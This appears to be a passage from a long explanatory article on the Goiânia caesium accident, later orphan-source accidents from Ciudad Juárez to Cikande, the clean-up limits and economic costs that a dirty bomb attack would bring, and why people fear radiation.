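The fear also affected people and goods from outside the contaminated area. Some residents faced discrimination, even from relatives. Sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals, cloth and cotton, fell by a quarter after the accident, although heavy contamination covered only about one square kilometre of one city. Still, CNEN found that about 90% of Goiânia's inhabitants suffered no significant loss in their standard of living or at work. Among people directly involved in the accident, about 30% reported significant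 effects at home and about 30% at work.

The effects lasted much longer for the families at the centre. In *Meu irmão comprou sem saber a cápsula de césio-137* (Johns, 2026), a survivor recalls that his brother bought the capsule without knowing what it was. In *Radyoaktif kapsül hurda deposuna satıldı! Goiania faciasını yaşayan Odesson anılarını yazıyor* (Son Dakika, 2026), a survivor named Odesson says that 56 members of his family were exposed and that people avoided them for years.

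Clean-up workers found that their own behaviour could calm people more than official statements did. Residents judged whether a house was clean by whether CNEN staff would accept water or coffee there, so CNEN encouraged its staff to accept. It also distributed 250,000 leaflets and ran a 24-hour telephone line.

Compensation was still in dispute nearly four decades later. In September 2026, Brazil's federal government granted a special pension to women affected by the accident after losing a court case that it could no longer appeal, according to O Tempo's *União concede pensão especial a vítimas do acidente com Césio-137 em Goiânia* (2026).

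### Later health

The health service that the state of Goiás set up for the people exposed divides them into three groups. The first has 40 people with radiation burns, doses above 0.2 Gy or large intakes of caesium. The second has 62 people with lower doses, from 0.05 to 0.2 Gy, or smaller intakes. The third has 880 people, made up of neighbours and of workers who dealt with the patients or the waste. *Systemic Arterial Hypertension in Patients Exposed to Cesium-137 in Goiânia-GO* (Rodrigues, Pinto and colleagues, 2017) reports that monitoring had found no statistically significant increase in illness or death from radiation.

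This is reassuring, but the groups are too small for it to prove much. Suppose everyone in the second group had received 0.2 Gy, the top of its range. At 5% per sievert, the linear model predicts

$$62 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.6$$

extra deaths from cancer, against about 12 that would happen anyway if a fifth of the group died of cancer. No study could detect that. People in the first group received much higher doses, so a few extra cancers among them are plausible, but with only 40 people they could easily go unnoticed.

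The same problem affects the study's own result. Twelve of the 48 people interviewed, or 25%, had been diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 28% of Brazilians generally. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 37%. The study was meant to include all 102 people in the first two groups, but nine had died, 23 refused, and others had moved or could not be found.

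Studies of the whole city cover more people but have less information about each person's dose. Lage, Freitas-Junior and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of ionizing radiation as a risk factor*, examined 4,105 breast cancer cases diagnosed in Goiânia between 2001 and 2010. The annual rate was 103 per 100,000 women in the central districts, where the accident happened, and 47 in the rest of the city. The gap may have arisen because women in the centre were older and better off and had easier access to health care, which made them more likely both to develop breast cancer and to have it found. Within the centre, small areas with more radiation did not have more cancer. The three small clusters of cases the researchers found were far from the contaminated sites.

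The radiation measurements date from 2010 to 2014, long after the clean-up, so they provide some evidence about whether central Goiânia is dangerous to live in now, but very little about what happened to people who handled the caesium in 1987. The researchers could also map only 58% of the central cases. But other studies, which followed the city's population for almost 30 years, also found no link between the accident and cancer rates. Lage and colleagues would have expected breast cancer to peak around 1997, ten years after the accident, but the rate rose gradually from 1988 to 2004 and then levelled off.

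### Goiânia as a model for an attack

Goiânia is good evidence that one radioactive source can contaminate homes, disrupt a regional economy and frighten far more people than it injures, even without an explosion. The accident also suggests that a city should prepare to screen hundreds of worried people for each contaminated person, and that choosing a waste site may delay the clean-up more than any technical problem.

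The deaths are a much poorer guide to what a dirty bomb would do. All four people who died had spent days close to concentrated material or had swallowed it, two of them at home and two at the scrapyard. They had no reason to stay away from it, and its glow attracted them. A bomb would scatter most of the material, bring emergency crews within minutes and make people wary of the debris. An attack with a similar source would therefore probably cause fewer radiation deaths than Goiânia did, unless large fragments survived or the authorities failed to recognise the radiation.

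The IAEA did not consider inhalation a major route of exposure at Goiânia, so the accident offers little evidence about breathing in radioactive dust from a passing cloud. The absence of serious lung exposure there does not show that people close to a blast would avoid it.

A dirty bomb may also be more disruptive than the accident was. Caesium spread around Goiânia over two weeks, on hands, on clothes and in the wind, and the authorities had to evacuate only 200 people. An explosion in a business district could contaminate many blocks at once. Sandia's New York scenarios, in which more than 100,000 people are evacuated, are closer to what planners fear, although those figures come from a model. Crews in Goiânia could demolish a small house and remove the soil from its yard, but demolishing an office tower would hardly be practical. After an attack, people would also worry about another one.

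Goiânia is a weaker guide to the fear and clean-up that would follow a dirty bomb attack. Chernobyl was fresh in people's minds in 1987, so the same accident might have caused less alarm in another decade. The clean-up limit chosen in Goiânia was a quarter of the 20 mSv at which American guidelines now recommend relocation, and a city that used the higher figure would have less to clean. But CNEN knew the international guidance and still felt unable to follow it, and officials would probably face at least as much pressure after an attack. Clean-up estimates that assume officials will follow the guidelines may therefore be too low.

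If someone spread radioactive material without an explosion or an announcement, the event would resemble Goiânia much more closely. Recognizing the accident there took 16 days, even though several patients had visible burns and had handled the same object. Emergency crews' detectors help only if a crew has some reason to come, and doctors would see no signs of exposure in people whose doses were too low to cause symptoms.

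## Other accidents with lost and stolen radioactive sources

The source at Goiânia had an owner and a licence until a clinic moved out and left it behind. It then became an orphan source, which is a radioactive source outside regulatory control because someone lost, abandoned, stole or never registered it. Similar accidents happened before Goiânia and have continued since. In some, the source stayed whole and badly injured the few people who handled it. In others, it went into a furnace with scrap metal, and the contamination reached people who had never been near the source.

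### How a source becomes an orphan

Orphan sources often begin as equipment that nobody wants any more. Delhi University bought a research irradiator containing cobalt-60 in 1969. A chemistry professor used it until retirement, and it then stood idle for more than 15 years, the Indian government told the Parliament of India. In February 2010 the university auctioned it, and a scrap dealer bought it. The university later blamed a "miscalculation" that the cobalt had outlived its radioactivity, according to PTI's *'Miscalculation that Cobalt-60 outlived its radioactive time'* (2010). If the irradiator still held its original cobalt, the fraction left after 41 years was

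$$(1/2)^{41/5.27} \approx 0.005$$

A very strong source can still kill after decaying to half a percent of its original strength. In April, workers at a scrap shop in the Mayapuri area of Delhi took the irradiator apart. Seven people received high doses and one of them died, according to India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB). World Nuclear News' *Orphan sources in Indian scrap market* reports eight patients, with doses from 0.4 to 3.7 Sv.

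The board had little chance of stopping the sale, because it had lost track of the irradiator. India Environment Portal's *Regulator's failure in radiation mishap* reports, citing sources inside the board, that it had never made an inventory of equipment bought before 1983, when the board was created. The details were in its predecessor's files, which nobody opened until the accident. The government later told India's parliament that it was improving the inventory and planned to install radiation detectors at airports, seaports and land crossings.

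In the early 1980s, eight generators powered by strontium-90 arrived in Georgia to run a radio link between two hydroelectric stations. Construction of one station stopped, nobody looked after the generators, and by the end of the 1990s someone had taken them apart. On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia were collecting firewood when they found two hot metal objects on a forest path, with the snow melted around them. They kept the objects beside them overnight for warmth and were vomiting within hours. IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) reports that one man went home after a month in hospital, another needed more than a year of treatment and repeated skin grafts, and the third died in May 2004. IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lilo* (2000) describes another accident in Georgia, in which 11 people received high doses and severe skin injuries at a site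 where a previous owner had abandoned sources.

Thieves also create orphan sources, often without wanting the radioactive material. In December 2013, armed men in Mexico stole a vehicle that was taking a category 1 cobalt source from a medical facility in Tijuana to a disposal site. The IAEA's *The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022) suggests that the source was not their target. Several people who came into contact with it received doses above Mexico's legal limit.

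### Samut Prakarn, 2000

Three people died in Samut Prakarn, near Bangkok, after a series of ordinary business decisions about an old cobalt treatment machine. A Bangkok hospital stopped using the machine in 1994. The manufacturer no longer made such machines, and the Canadian company that could supply a new one would not take back another maker's source. The hospital had no room to store the old machine, so it sold the machine and its source to the Canadian company's local agent. The hospital did not tell the regulator, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002).

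An inspection in 1996 apparently showed that the agent had three unlicensed sources. But the Thai regulator had only eight inspectors for about 650 licences, and the sources stayed where they were. When the agent lost the lease on its warehouse in 1999, it moved three machines to a car park owned by its parent company. The fence had gaps, and people from the flats across the street played football beside the machines.

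In late January 2000, some scrap collectors obtained part of one machine, which they said they had bought. It carried the trefoil, the international radiation warning symbol, but they did not know what the symbol meant and could not read the label. On 1 February they took the part to a junkyard, where the source fell out unnoticed. Two junkyard workers soon began vomiting. They went home for the Chinese New Year holiday, came back still ill, and kept working near the source. By 12 February the junkyard's owner suspected that the scrap was making them sick and asked a collector to take some of it away, but the source remained in the pile.

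Six days later, doctors at the local hospital compared three patients with very similar symptoms and called the regulator. Two officers arrived within an hour and a half. They first tracked down two discarded pieces of metal that turned out to be harmless. That evening, as they drove towards the junkyard, their detectors' reading rose to about 20 times normal. Beside the scrap pile, the dose rate was as high as 10 Sv an hour.

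Officials considered evacuating the neighbourhood but decided against it, because the radiation was confined to the junkyard and they feared causing panic. This was probably the right decision, since the capsule had not leaked. The recovery crew filmed the site, rehearsed with a dummy and worked from behind a lead wall. Shortly after midnight on 20 February, they recovered the source using an electromagnet on a bamboo pole. No one on the crew received more than 32 mSv.

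Ten people had received high doses. Doctors estimated from the symptoms that four of them, all at the junkyard, had received more than 6 Gy. Three of the four died of infections within two months, and the fourth, the junkyard's owner, survived. The scrap collectors had whole-body doses of about 2 Gy or less, but they had serious burns where they had touched or leaned against the metal.

Fear also spread among people who had not been injured. Five pregnant women lived within 50 metres of the source, and one had an abortion although specialists had told her the risk to the baby was low. Many people wrongly believed that the victims' bodies were radioactive, and a *Bangkok Post* headline at the time reported that frightened residents had forced a family to move a cremation.

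The IAEA found strong parallels with an accident in Istanbul just over a year earlier and concluded that applying the lessons of Istanbul could have prevented this one. It also called for a warning sign that people would understand more easily than the trefoil, much as it had after Goiânia.

### Ciudad Juárez, 1984

The source at Samut Prakarn could easily have gone on to a metal works with the rest of the scrap. In a furnace, cobalt mixes into the molten steel and stays there. Caesium separates from the steel in the heat, the head of Thailand's nuclear agency told Castanet, a Canadian news site, after a caesium gauge went missing from a power plant. Caesium leaves traces in the furnace and can escape with the fumes.

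In December 1983, a scrapyard in Ciudad Juárez, just across the border from Texas, bought parts of an old radiotherapy machine whose source was already broken. The source had held thousands of tiny cobalt pellets. Some scattered around the yard, and others stuck to a crane's magnet and mixed with outgoing steel, according to *Contaminated Rebar from Juarez*, an account by ORAU, a US research and education consortium. More pellets fell from open lorries on the way to the foundries. From about 10 December, one foundry turned the scrap into reinforcing bars for concrete, and another made bases for restaurant tables.

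Nobody knew the steel was contaminated until 16 January 1984, when a lorry delivering some of it took a wrong turn at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and set off a roadside radiation monitor. Officials identified the load as reinforcing bars from a foundry in Chihuahua. NRC's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident* describes the search that followed. Customs officers stopped five more lorry loads at the border. State officials checked the customer lists of four distributors and found contaminated bars in six states. In Arizona, builders had already finished about 27 concrete projects with the bars, including houses.

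The table bases took longer to find. ORAU says investigators identified both foundries within three days, but according to the NRC's chronology, they found the second on 24 January, eight days after the alarm. By then its owner had sent 33,000 castings to 1,400 customers across the United States. A state trooper with a radiation detector in his patrol car found one load on an Illinois toll road. About 1,500 tons of reinforcing bars went back to Mexico, including some uncontaminated ones, because crews did not always try to separate them from the rest.

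The NRC knew of no significant exposure in the United States. Most of the steel gave off little radiation, although a few spots were much stronger. The problem was far more serious in Mexico, where survey teams found pellets in streets and along roads. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA 1999) gives estimated doses there of 3–7 Sv for seven people, 0.25–3 Sv for 73 and lower doses for about 700. Nobody died, even though some of those doses are in the range that killed people at Goiânia, so either the estimates are too high or the doses built up slowly, as they did for the scrap dealer who survived at Goiânia. The accident led the United States to start checking imported goods for radioactivity.

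### Cikande, 2025–2026

Those checks mattered four decades later, when caesium from a furnace got into food. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected several shipments of frozen shrimp from Indonesia, according to *Govt targets Cs-137 decontamination completed in two weeks*, a report by Indonesia's national news agency, Antara. Walmart and other American companies recalled shrimp from the same processor. The recalls were a precaution, as the FDA had measured about 68 becquerels per kilogram in one sample, far below the 1,200 at which it normally intervenes.

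The trail led to a smelter called PT Peter Metal Technology in the Modern Cikande Industrial Estate in Serang, west of Jakarta. Antara's *Indonesia guarantees safety of US-bound shrimp, spices* (2026) reports that radioactive material hidden in scrap metal had vaporised in the smelter and the air had carried particles across the estate. The origin of the scrap is less clear. In October 2025, Jakarta Globe (2025) reported that the authorities had confirmed it was imported. Mongabay's *Radioactive leak in Banten exposes workers to danger, reveals regulatory failures* (2025) reports that officials admitted lapses that let radioactive scrap into the country unchecked. Antara's 2026 article names neither a country of origin nor the source's original owner, and without those nobody can say how control of the source was first lost.

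The first official assurances were too optimistic. In late September 2025, a senior minister said that the contamination was confined to the estate and had not affected exports, as Sulistiyandari reports in *Indonesia begins cleanup of radioactive Cs-137 in Cikande*. The FDA had already turned shrimp away by then. Teams went on to find caesium in 22 factories and at 12 places outside them, including homes, stalls and empty land. A photograph published with Hanung's *Irradiated neighbourhood* shows a warning sticker on a kiosk in front of a house, marked 23.9 microsieverts an hour. Someone who stayed at that spot constantly would reach 20 mSv, the American relocation guideline for a whole year, in

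$$20{,}000 / 23.9 \approx 837 \text{ hours}$$

or about five weeks. The government moved nearly 100 residents out.

The health ministry screened 1,562 workers within five kilometres and gave Prussian blue to those who might have taken in caesium. Fifteen people tested positive, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Cesium-137 Found in Indonesia's Frozen Shrimp, UGM Physicist Urges Strict Radiation Inspection*. The university describes most exposures as manageable with decontamination, medicine and long-term monitoring.

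Crews removed more than 550 tonnes of contaminated material, and the authorities struggled to find somewhere secure to put it, much as the authorities in Goiânia had. Asia News Network's *Nearly 100 residents relocated from radioactive red zones in Indonesia's Banten* reports that 21 of the 22 factories had permission to restart while seven of the 12 other places were still contaminated. According to Antara, the environment ministry later declared every site safe except one house, where new traces had turned up. The government ended the emergency phase on 19 October 2026, fourteen months after the FDA rejected the shrimp. A task force will continue the follow-up work.

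The effect on trade has lasted longer than the clean-up. Indonesia now certifies each shipment of shrimp and spices for the American market. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it issued certificates for 6,291 containers of shrimp worth about $933 million, and the United States did not reject any certified shipment. (Antara values the 1,235 containers of certified spices at $2.7 billion, which is over $2 million a container and probably a mistake.) An FDA delegation inspected the certifying bodies, factories and laboratories in May 2026. In June, Indonesia opened its first laboratory for testing fishery products for radioactivity, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia launches 1st radioactivity testing lab to boost seafood exports* (2026). The $933 million is the value of the certified shrimp, not a loss, but this trade now depends on tests that exporters did not need before one smelter melted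 radioactive scrap.

### Who gets hurt, who notices and who pays

| Date | Place | People harmed | Spread | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Ciudad Juárez, Mexico | No deaths; about 80 people with estimated doses above 0.25 Sv | Streets and foundries in Mexico; steel in the United States | 1,500 tons of steel returned; 33,000 table bases to trace |
| 2000 | Samut Prakarn, Thailand | 3 deaths; 7 others with high doses | None | Hospital care; check-ups for 862 neighbours |
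| 2001 | Lia, Georgia | 1 death; 2 others injured | None reported | Treatment abroad; a winter recovery operation |
| 2010 | Mayapuri, India | 1 death; 6 or 7 others injured | Pieces of the source in at least two shops | Survey of the whole market; university radiation work suspended |
| 2013 | Hueypoxtla, Mexico | No deaths reported; several people above the legal dose limit | People near the source exposed | Ten-day national response |
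| 2025–26 | Cikande, Indonesia | No deaths reported; 15 people tested positive | 22 factories, 12 other places, exported shrimp | Homes emptied; jobs lost; export certificates |

Five people died in these six accidents, and all five had handled a source or spent hours close to one. Distance protected almost everyone else, even in crowded neighbourhoods. At Lia, doctors screened about 300 local people and found no radiation injuries.

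Recognition was slow where nobody knew that a source was missing. It took 17 days at Samut Prakarn, 20 at Lia and more than five weeks at Ciudad Juárez. A doctor saw one of the Lia men two days after the exposure but treated him for poisoning, because the man did not mention the hot object. At Hueypoxtla, however, the authorities knew what the thieves had taken, and the search was under way by 2 December, within about a day of the theft. An attacker would therefore probably have much less time to use a source stolen from an owner who kept track of it than one taken from a forgotten store.

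People with no connection to the source often bore the losses. American restaurants had to give up their tables, and Indonesian factory workers lost their jobs. Growing fear among local people also led the Georgian government to send a team into the mountains in midwinter to remove the Lia sources, although they lay far from any village and the IAEA saw no urgent need to remove them.

The record is skewed because it includes only accidents that somebody discovered. If the driver at Los Alamos had known the way, the contaminated steel might have stayed in American buildings unnoticed. Of the eight sources from the Georgian generators, four turned up in 1998 and 1999 without having injured anyone, two injured the men from Lia, and two were still missing when the IAEA published its report in 2014. Only the two that injured people prompted a full international investigation. There have therefore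 probably been many more accidents than the published cases suggest, and the typical one was probably milder. Some deaths may also be missing from the record, since doctors often mistook radiation sickness for something else.

Countries were still reporting contaminated manufactured goods and radioactive sources in metal recycling in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which cites the IAEA's incident database. No one knows how often a source reaches a furnace. The NRC studied the risk of steel mills melting industrial gauges but could not estimate it because the data did not exist.

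## What contamination costs

At Goiânia and Cikande, the authorities were still emptying homes, removing soil and checking goods long after they had found the radioactive material. A dirty bomb would bring the same kinds of cost, probably on a larger scale. Survey teams would map the contamination and estimate the dose at each address. Authorities would then choose a dose limit and close the places that exceeded it. The size of the closed area and the length of the closure would largely determine the costs of relocation, clean-up and waste disposal, as well as the losses in business and property value. Because the dose limit determines which places close, it would affect all of these costs.

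### Limits for leaving and returning

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends evacuation where people would receive 50 mSv over the first four days, according to GAO's 2019 report. After that, it recommends relocation where the projected dose exceeds 20 mSv in the first year or 5 mSv in any later year. These guidelines are only advice, and state or local officials may make the actual decisions.

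For caesium-137, the limit for later years is the more important one. If a street gives a dose of 20 mSv in the first year, decay alone reduces the second year's dose only to

$$20 \times (1/2)^{1/30.17} \approx 19.5 \text{ mSv}$$

and takes about 60 years to bring it down to 5 mSv. A street with a first-year dose of 12 mSv would pass the first test and then fail the second, unless weather and clean-up crews had removed more than half of the contamination by then. (The two figures fit together better after a reactor accident, when much of the early dose comes from substances that decay within months.)

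Neither figure is a target for the finished clean-up. The United States had no such target for attacks when *Economic Consequences of a Rad/Nuc Attack* (Reichmuth, Short and colleagues, 2005) compared the limits that officials might borrow from elsewhere. The table applies some of these limits to a street where residents would otherwise receive 20 mSv a year. The cancer risks use the linear model's 5% per sievert and assume that a resident receives exactly the limit every year.

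| Yearly limit | Where it comes from | Reduction needed | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | EPA relocation guideline, first year | None | 0.1% after one year |
| 5 mSv | EPA relocation guideline, later years | 4-fold | 0.75% after 30 years |
| 1 mSv | Health Physics Society, a professional body | 20-fold | 0.15% after 30 years |
| 0.25 mSv | NRC rule for sites whose licence is ending | 80-fold | 0.04% after 30 years |
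| 0.15 mSv | EPA practice at Superfund hazardous waste sites | 133-fold | 0.02% after 30 years |

The strictest limit is about a fifteenth of the average natural background dose in the United Kingdom.

People have argued for two decades over which limit to use. In January 2006 the Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines that allowed much looser clean-up limits than those for Superfund sites, nuclear power plants and nuclear waste dumps. Critics said people who returned would face a high risk of cancer, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Issues Cleanup Guidelines for Dirty Bomb Attack* (2006). Committee to Bridge the Gap (2013), a campaign group, objected that the department's 2008 guidance covered nuclear weapons and dirty bombs together. It argued that this let officials use the devastation of a nuclear explosion to justify looser limits for a few contaminated blocks.

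That objection is reasonable, since a limit that makes sense for a ruined city may be too lax for a district that crews could clean properly. But each further tightening prevents fewer deaths. Suppose 12,000 people, the number relocated in the smaller of Sandia's two New York scenarios, returned and lived at the limit for 30 years. On the linear model, tightening the limit from 5 mSv to 1 mSv would prevent about 72 cancer deaths, and tightening it again to 0.15 mSv would prevent about 15 more. If the second step cost an extra billion dollars, that would be about $65 million per death prevented, and people would probably have to wait longer to go home.

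Local officials may choose a strict limit anyway. One of GAO's experts expected that communities would always want a cleaner result than federal guidance recommends, largely to protect their trade and image. A city that depends on visitors could lose more from a reputation for contamination than it would save on clean-up by accepting a looser limit.

### Cleaning or demolishing

Caesium is hard to remove from a city because it soaks into building materials and binds to soil. Water can carry it into the pores of concrete and brick, where hoses and brushes cannot reach it, and crews may have to grind off the surface of concrete. In soil, it binds tightly to clay, so rain washes little of it out of most soils and most of it stays near the top of undisturbed ground. Crews can remove it with the topsoil, as they did at Goiânia, but they must then dispose of a large volume of soil.

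Engineers describe the result as a decontamination factor, which is the contamination before cleaning divided by the contamination afterwards. A factor of 10 leaves a tenth of the material in place. For an ordinary urban area, Reichmuth and colleagues put the combined cost of clean-up and rebuilding, in 2005 dollars, at

- $159 million per square kilometre for a factor of up to 2
- $227 million for a factor of 2 to 10
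- $495 million for a factor above 10.

Most of the last increase is the cost of replacing buildings. Reducing contamination more than tenfold is difficult, and cleaning can cost more than the property is worth, so in the cost model, crews demolish heavily contaminated buildings instead of cleaning them.

On a street where the dose is 20 mSv a year, a limit of 5 mSv requires cutting the dose by a factor of 4, and the buildings can stay. A limit of 1 mSv requires cutting it by a factor of 20, which in the model means demolition. Both limits have respectable backing, so the choice between them could determine whether a neighbourhood is torn down.

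The cost estimates are rough. The model originally dealt with accidents that spread plutonium, which behaves differently from caesium. It also had no data for very dense districts, so for those the researchers used the cost of clearing the World Trade Center site after the 2001 attacks, which gave $24 billion per square kilometre for clean-up alone. That is almost 90 times the model's clean-up figure for an ordinary urban area with heavy contamination. The researchers acknowledged that the site was not typical even of New York.

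### The measured cost of one building

The 2019 caesium release in Seattle shows what a real clean-up cost. It happened on the loading dock of a University of Washington research building, during work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that helps to remove unwanted radioactive sources. The caesium spread inside the building through the ventilation and the lift shaft, and some reached the roof next door. The university closed the whole building for almost two years, until April 2021. NNSA estimated the total cost at $156 million, according to GAO's 2024 report.

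That is about $780,000 for each of the roughly 200 people who had to move out. The closure also disrupted more than 80 research programmes worth tens of millions of dollars. Some researchers could not find another laboratory and had to look for jobs elsewhere.

*Achieving Termination of Radiological Controls Following a Cesium-137 Release* (Bliss, 2021) shows why the work took so long. An opening in the loading dock wall had let air into the gap between the building's concrete structure and its brick facing. Fibreglass insulation in the gap trapped caesium like a filter, and crews found it near laboratory windows several floors up. They had to clean or remove ventilation ducts, decontaminate the lift shaft and grind down concrete in the parking area. They also took soil samples from under cracks in the pavement. Then they had to survey the building again to show that it was clean enough.

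The early estimates were far too low. NNSA's *The 2019 Sealed Source Recovery Incident at the University of Washington*, a presentation from 2020, put spending and commitments at $36 million, with another $30–36 million to come, for a total of $66–72 million. The later figure is more than twice that, although it may include costs the 2020 estimate left out.

The clean-up standard was strict. According to Bliss, surfaces had to meet the NRC's screening values for caesium, which correspond to a dose of 0.25 mSv a year, and the remaining contamination had to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The first requirement alone is 80 times stricter than the first-year relocation guideline. If officials accepted a looser limit after an attack, multiplying $156 million by the number of buildings in a contaminated district could greatly overstate the cost. It could also understate the cost, because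 Seattle had only one building to clean, whereas hundreds of owners might compete for the same few specialist contractors after an attack.

### Estimates for an attack

Economists who estimate the cost of an attack have to assume how long places would stay closed. In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks*, Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt (2007) studied the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They could not predict when dock workers would return or when officials would declare the ports safe, so they calculated the losses for three lengths of closure.

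| Closure | Estimated loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $300 million | $20 million |
| 120 days | $63 billion | $525 million |
| One year | $252 billion | $690 million |

A short closure costs little because most ships would wait and businesses could get supplies through other ports. In a long closure, factories and shops across the country run out of parts and goods. The study used an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others. Such models usually keep those purchases in fixed proportions, so they tend to overestimate the cost of long disruptions. Over a whole year, many companies would find other suppliers and routes.

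The study's figures are not entirely consistent, since its conclusion gives a range of $130 million to $100 billion for the same closures. For the more serious of its two attack scenarios, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt put losses from the port closure at $30–100 billion and decontamination at $10–100 billion. The other losses are much smaller: $1–3 billion in lost business in the contaminated area, $100–200 million in property value and at most $100 million for evacuation. These smaller figures depend on the optimistic assumptions that residents go home after a week and that, for one year, property loses a quarter of its value and business activity falls by 10%. The researchers described the ranges as preliminary.

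*Assessment of the regional economic impacts of catastrophic events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2012) looks at downtown Los Angeles and distinguishes between losses from resources the region can no longer use, such as damaged or closed buildings, and losses from changes in what people are willing to do. To measure the second kind, the researchers gave a national panel descriptions of a dirty bomb attack and an earthquake, and asked whether they would still visit Los Angeles, work there or buy its products. Respondents were much more reluctant after the dirty bomb than after the earthquake, according to Decision Research's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*.

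The team put the answers into a computable general equilibrium model, which adjusts prices and wages until supply matches demand across the economy. In the model, reluctance becomes a cost because employers must pay more to attract workers and businesses must cut prices to keep customers. CREATE, the University of Southern California centre behind the study, put the total at nearly $16 billion over ten years. Adam Rose, one of the researchers, said the change in behaviour cost 15 times as much as the immediate damage.

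This is the clearest attempt to estimate the financial cost of fear, but it relies on what people said they would do after reading about an imaginary attack. Some would probably change their minds once the area had reopened and nothing further had happened. Others might react more strongly to a real attack than to a written description. No such attack has happened, so their answers can't be checked against what people actually do.

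The two Sandia studies of New York that estimated 1,500 and 800 evacuation deaths put the economic cost at $30 billion for the larger source and $24 billion for the smaller one. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites the lower figure to argue for stronger controls on radioactive sources. It adds that governments would probably overreact by restricting trade in these sources, which many patients depend on. None of the published totals appears to include the cost of such restrictions.

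Sandia lacked the time and money for a full analysis of the smaller source, so it scaled down results from its first study where it could. The two figures are therefore not fully independent. For the smaller source, the cost is 20% lower, the number of evacuees is almost 50% lower, and the number of people relocated for longer is 14% lower. This fits the idea that long closures cost more than brief evacuations, though the scaling may have produced part of the pattern.

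In *Economic Impacts of a Radiological Dispersal Device*, a presentation of Sandia's work, Trost and Vargas (2020) note that the response determines many of the costs, and that the relocation threshold they used is guidance, not law. One of GAO's experts thought the totals too low for other cities, because New York has solid response plans and many modern buildings whose outer panels crews can replace, which makes cleaning easier. The expert also warned that stricter local limits would raise the cost further.

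### How much of the cost comes from behaviour

| Case | Total cost | Part due to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ports, more serious scenario | About $41–203 billion, adding up the parts | 2–3% if only lost business and property value count; half to three-quarters if fear also causes the whole port closure |
| Downtown Los Angeles | Nearly $16 billion over ten years | About $15 billion, if Rose's ratio applies to the whole total |
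| New York, larger and smaller source | $30 billion and $24 billion | No published breakdown |
| Seattle building | $156 million | Probably very little |

The range for the ports is so wide because a closure would have several causes at once, and nobody can say how many days each would account for. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt expected dock workers to worry about returning and shippers about sending goods, while decontamination would keep parts of the ports shut in any case.

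GAO's 2024 report says most of the loss in New York would be "socioeconomic". That term covers evacuation, clean-up and long closures as well as fear, so it does not show how much of the loss would come from people's behaviour. GAO described the same figures as effects on gross domestic product (GDP) in 2019 and as damages and economic losses in 2024. These differ because clean-up spending is a loss to the city but counts towards GDP.

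Seattle's costs were almost entirely physical, which shows that contamination can be very expensive even when the public stays calm. Reassurance alone would therefore not remove the cost of an attack, but it could reduce it substantially in a financial district if the Los Angeles estimate is even roughly right.

Many businesses would have to bear their losses themselves or ask the government for help. GAO reports that insurers generally exclude or restrict coverage for radiological attacks because the risk is uncertain and the losses could be catastrophic. GAO regards the possible cost as an implicit liability for the federal government.

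### How a different limit changes the cost

The largest published figures come from applying the strictest clean-up limits to the most expensive property. In a preliminary estimate for New York, Reichmuth and colleagues found that cleaning up to the Superfund level of 0.15 mSv a year would bring the total cost of an attack to about half of annual US economic output. Across their wider set of cases, most of them nuclear explosions, costs generally rose steeply once the limit was stricter than 5 mSv a year. The New York figure is hard to take literally, because it depends on the World Trade Center costs and no government would spend that much to remove so small a dose. It still shows what could happen if officials applied ordinary clean-up rules to an attack without considering the consequences.

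Rosoff and von Winterfeldt found that a limit of 1 mSv a year instead of 0.15 mSv, together with cheaper waste disposal, could cut clean-up costs by a factor of 1,000. The higher limit is less than seven times the lower one, so much of the saving probably comes from paying close to landfill prices for the waste instead of the prices that specialist radioactive waste sites charge. That saving may be hard to obtain, because some community would have to accept the waste in its landfill. At Goiânia, the search for a waste site delayed the clean-up by weeks.

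The US government is reviewing its radiation rules but has so far kept the main dose limits. The May 2025 executive order challenged the linear model and told the NRC to consider fixed limits. The Energy Department has already dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement from its rules, Fortune (2026) reports. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Below those limits, it would replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement with a graded approach, in which licensees must do more as doses approach the limit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991.

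*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the rule was still a proposal in late August 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that the NRC planned to issue final rules in November. The NRC expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million. Together, these annual savings from routine operations are less than a tenth of the cost of the Seattle release.

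The proposed rule applies to the NRC's licensees and would not change the EPA's relocation guidelines, so it would have little direct effect on how many people had to leave their homes after an attack. It could matter more for a clean-up like Seattle's, where crews had to meet a numerical limit and then reduce contamination further if they reasonably could. Without the second requirement, crews could stop once they met the limit. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that would have saved in Seattle. The saving might be small, because crews would still have had to find the caesium inside the walls and ducts to show that the building met the limit.

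## How fear of radiation causes harm

In the study of downtown Los Angeles, most of the cost of an attack came from people's reluctance to return, although few would have received a dose large enough to matter. Psychologists have studied this gap between fear and dose since the 1970s, mainly because of nuclear power.

### Why people fear radiation more than its measured risk

The best-known explanation for the fear of radiation comes from *Perception of Risk* (1987), psychologist Paul Slovic's review of surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics. The ratings fell into two clusters. One, which Slovic called dread, covers hazards that people feel unable to control, that could kill many at once, and that harm people who get none of the benefit. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear accidents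 and radioactive waste scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

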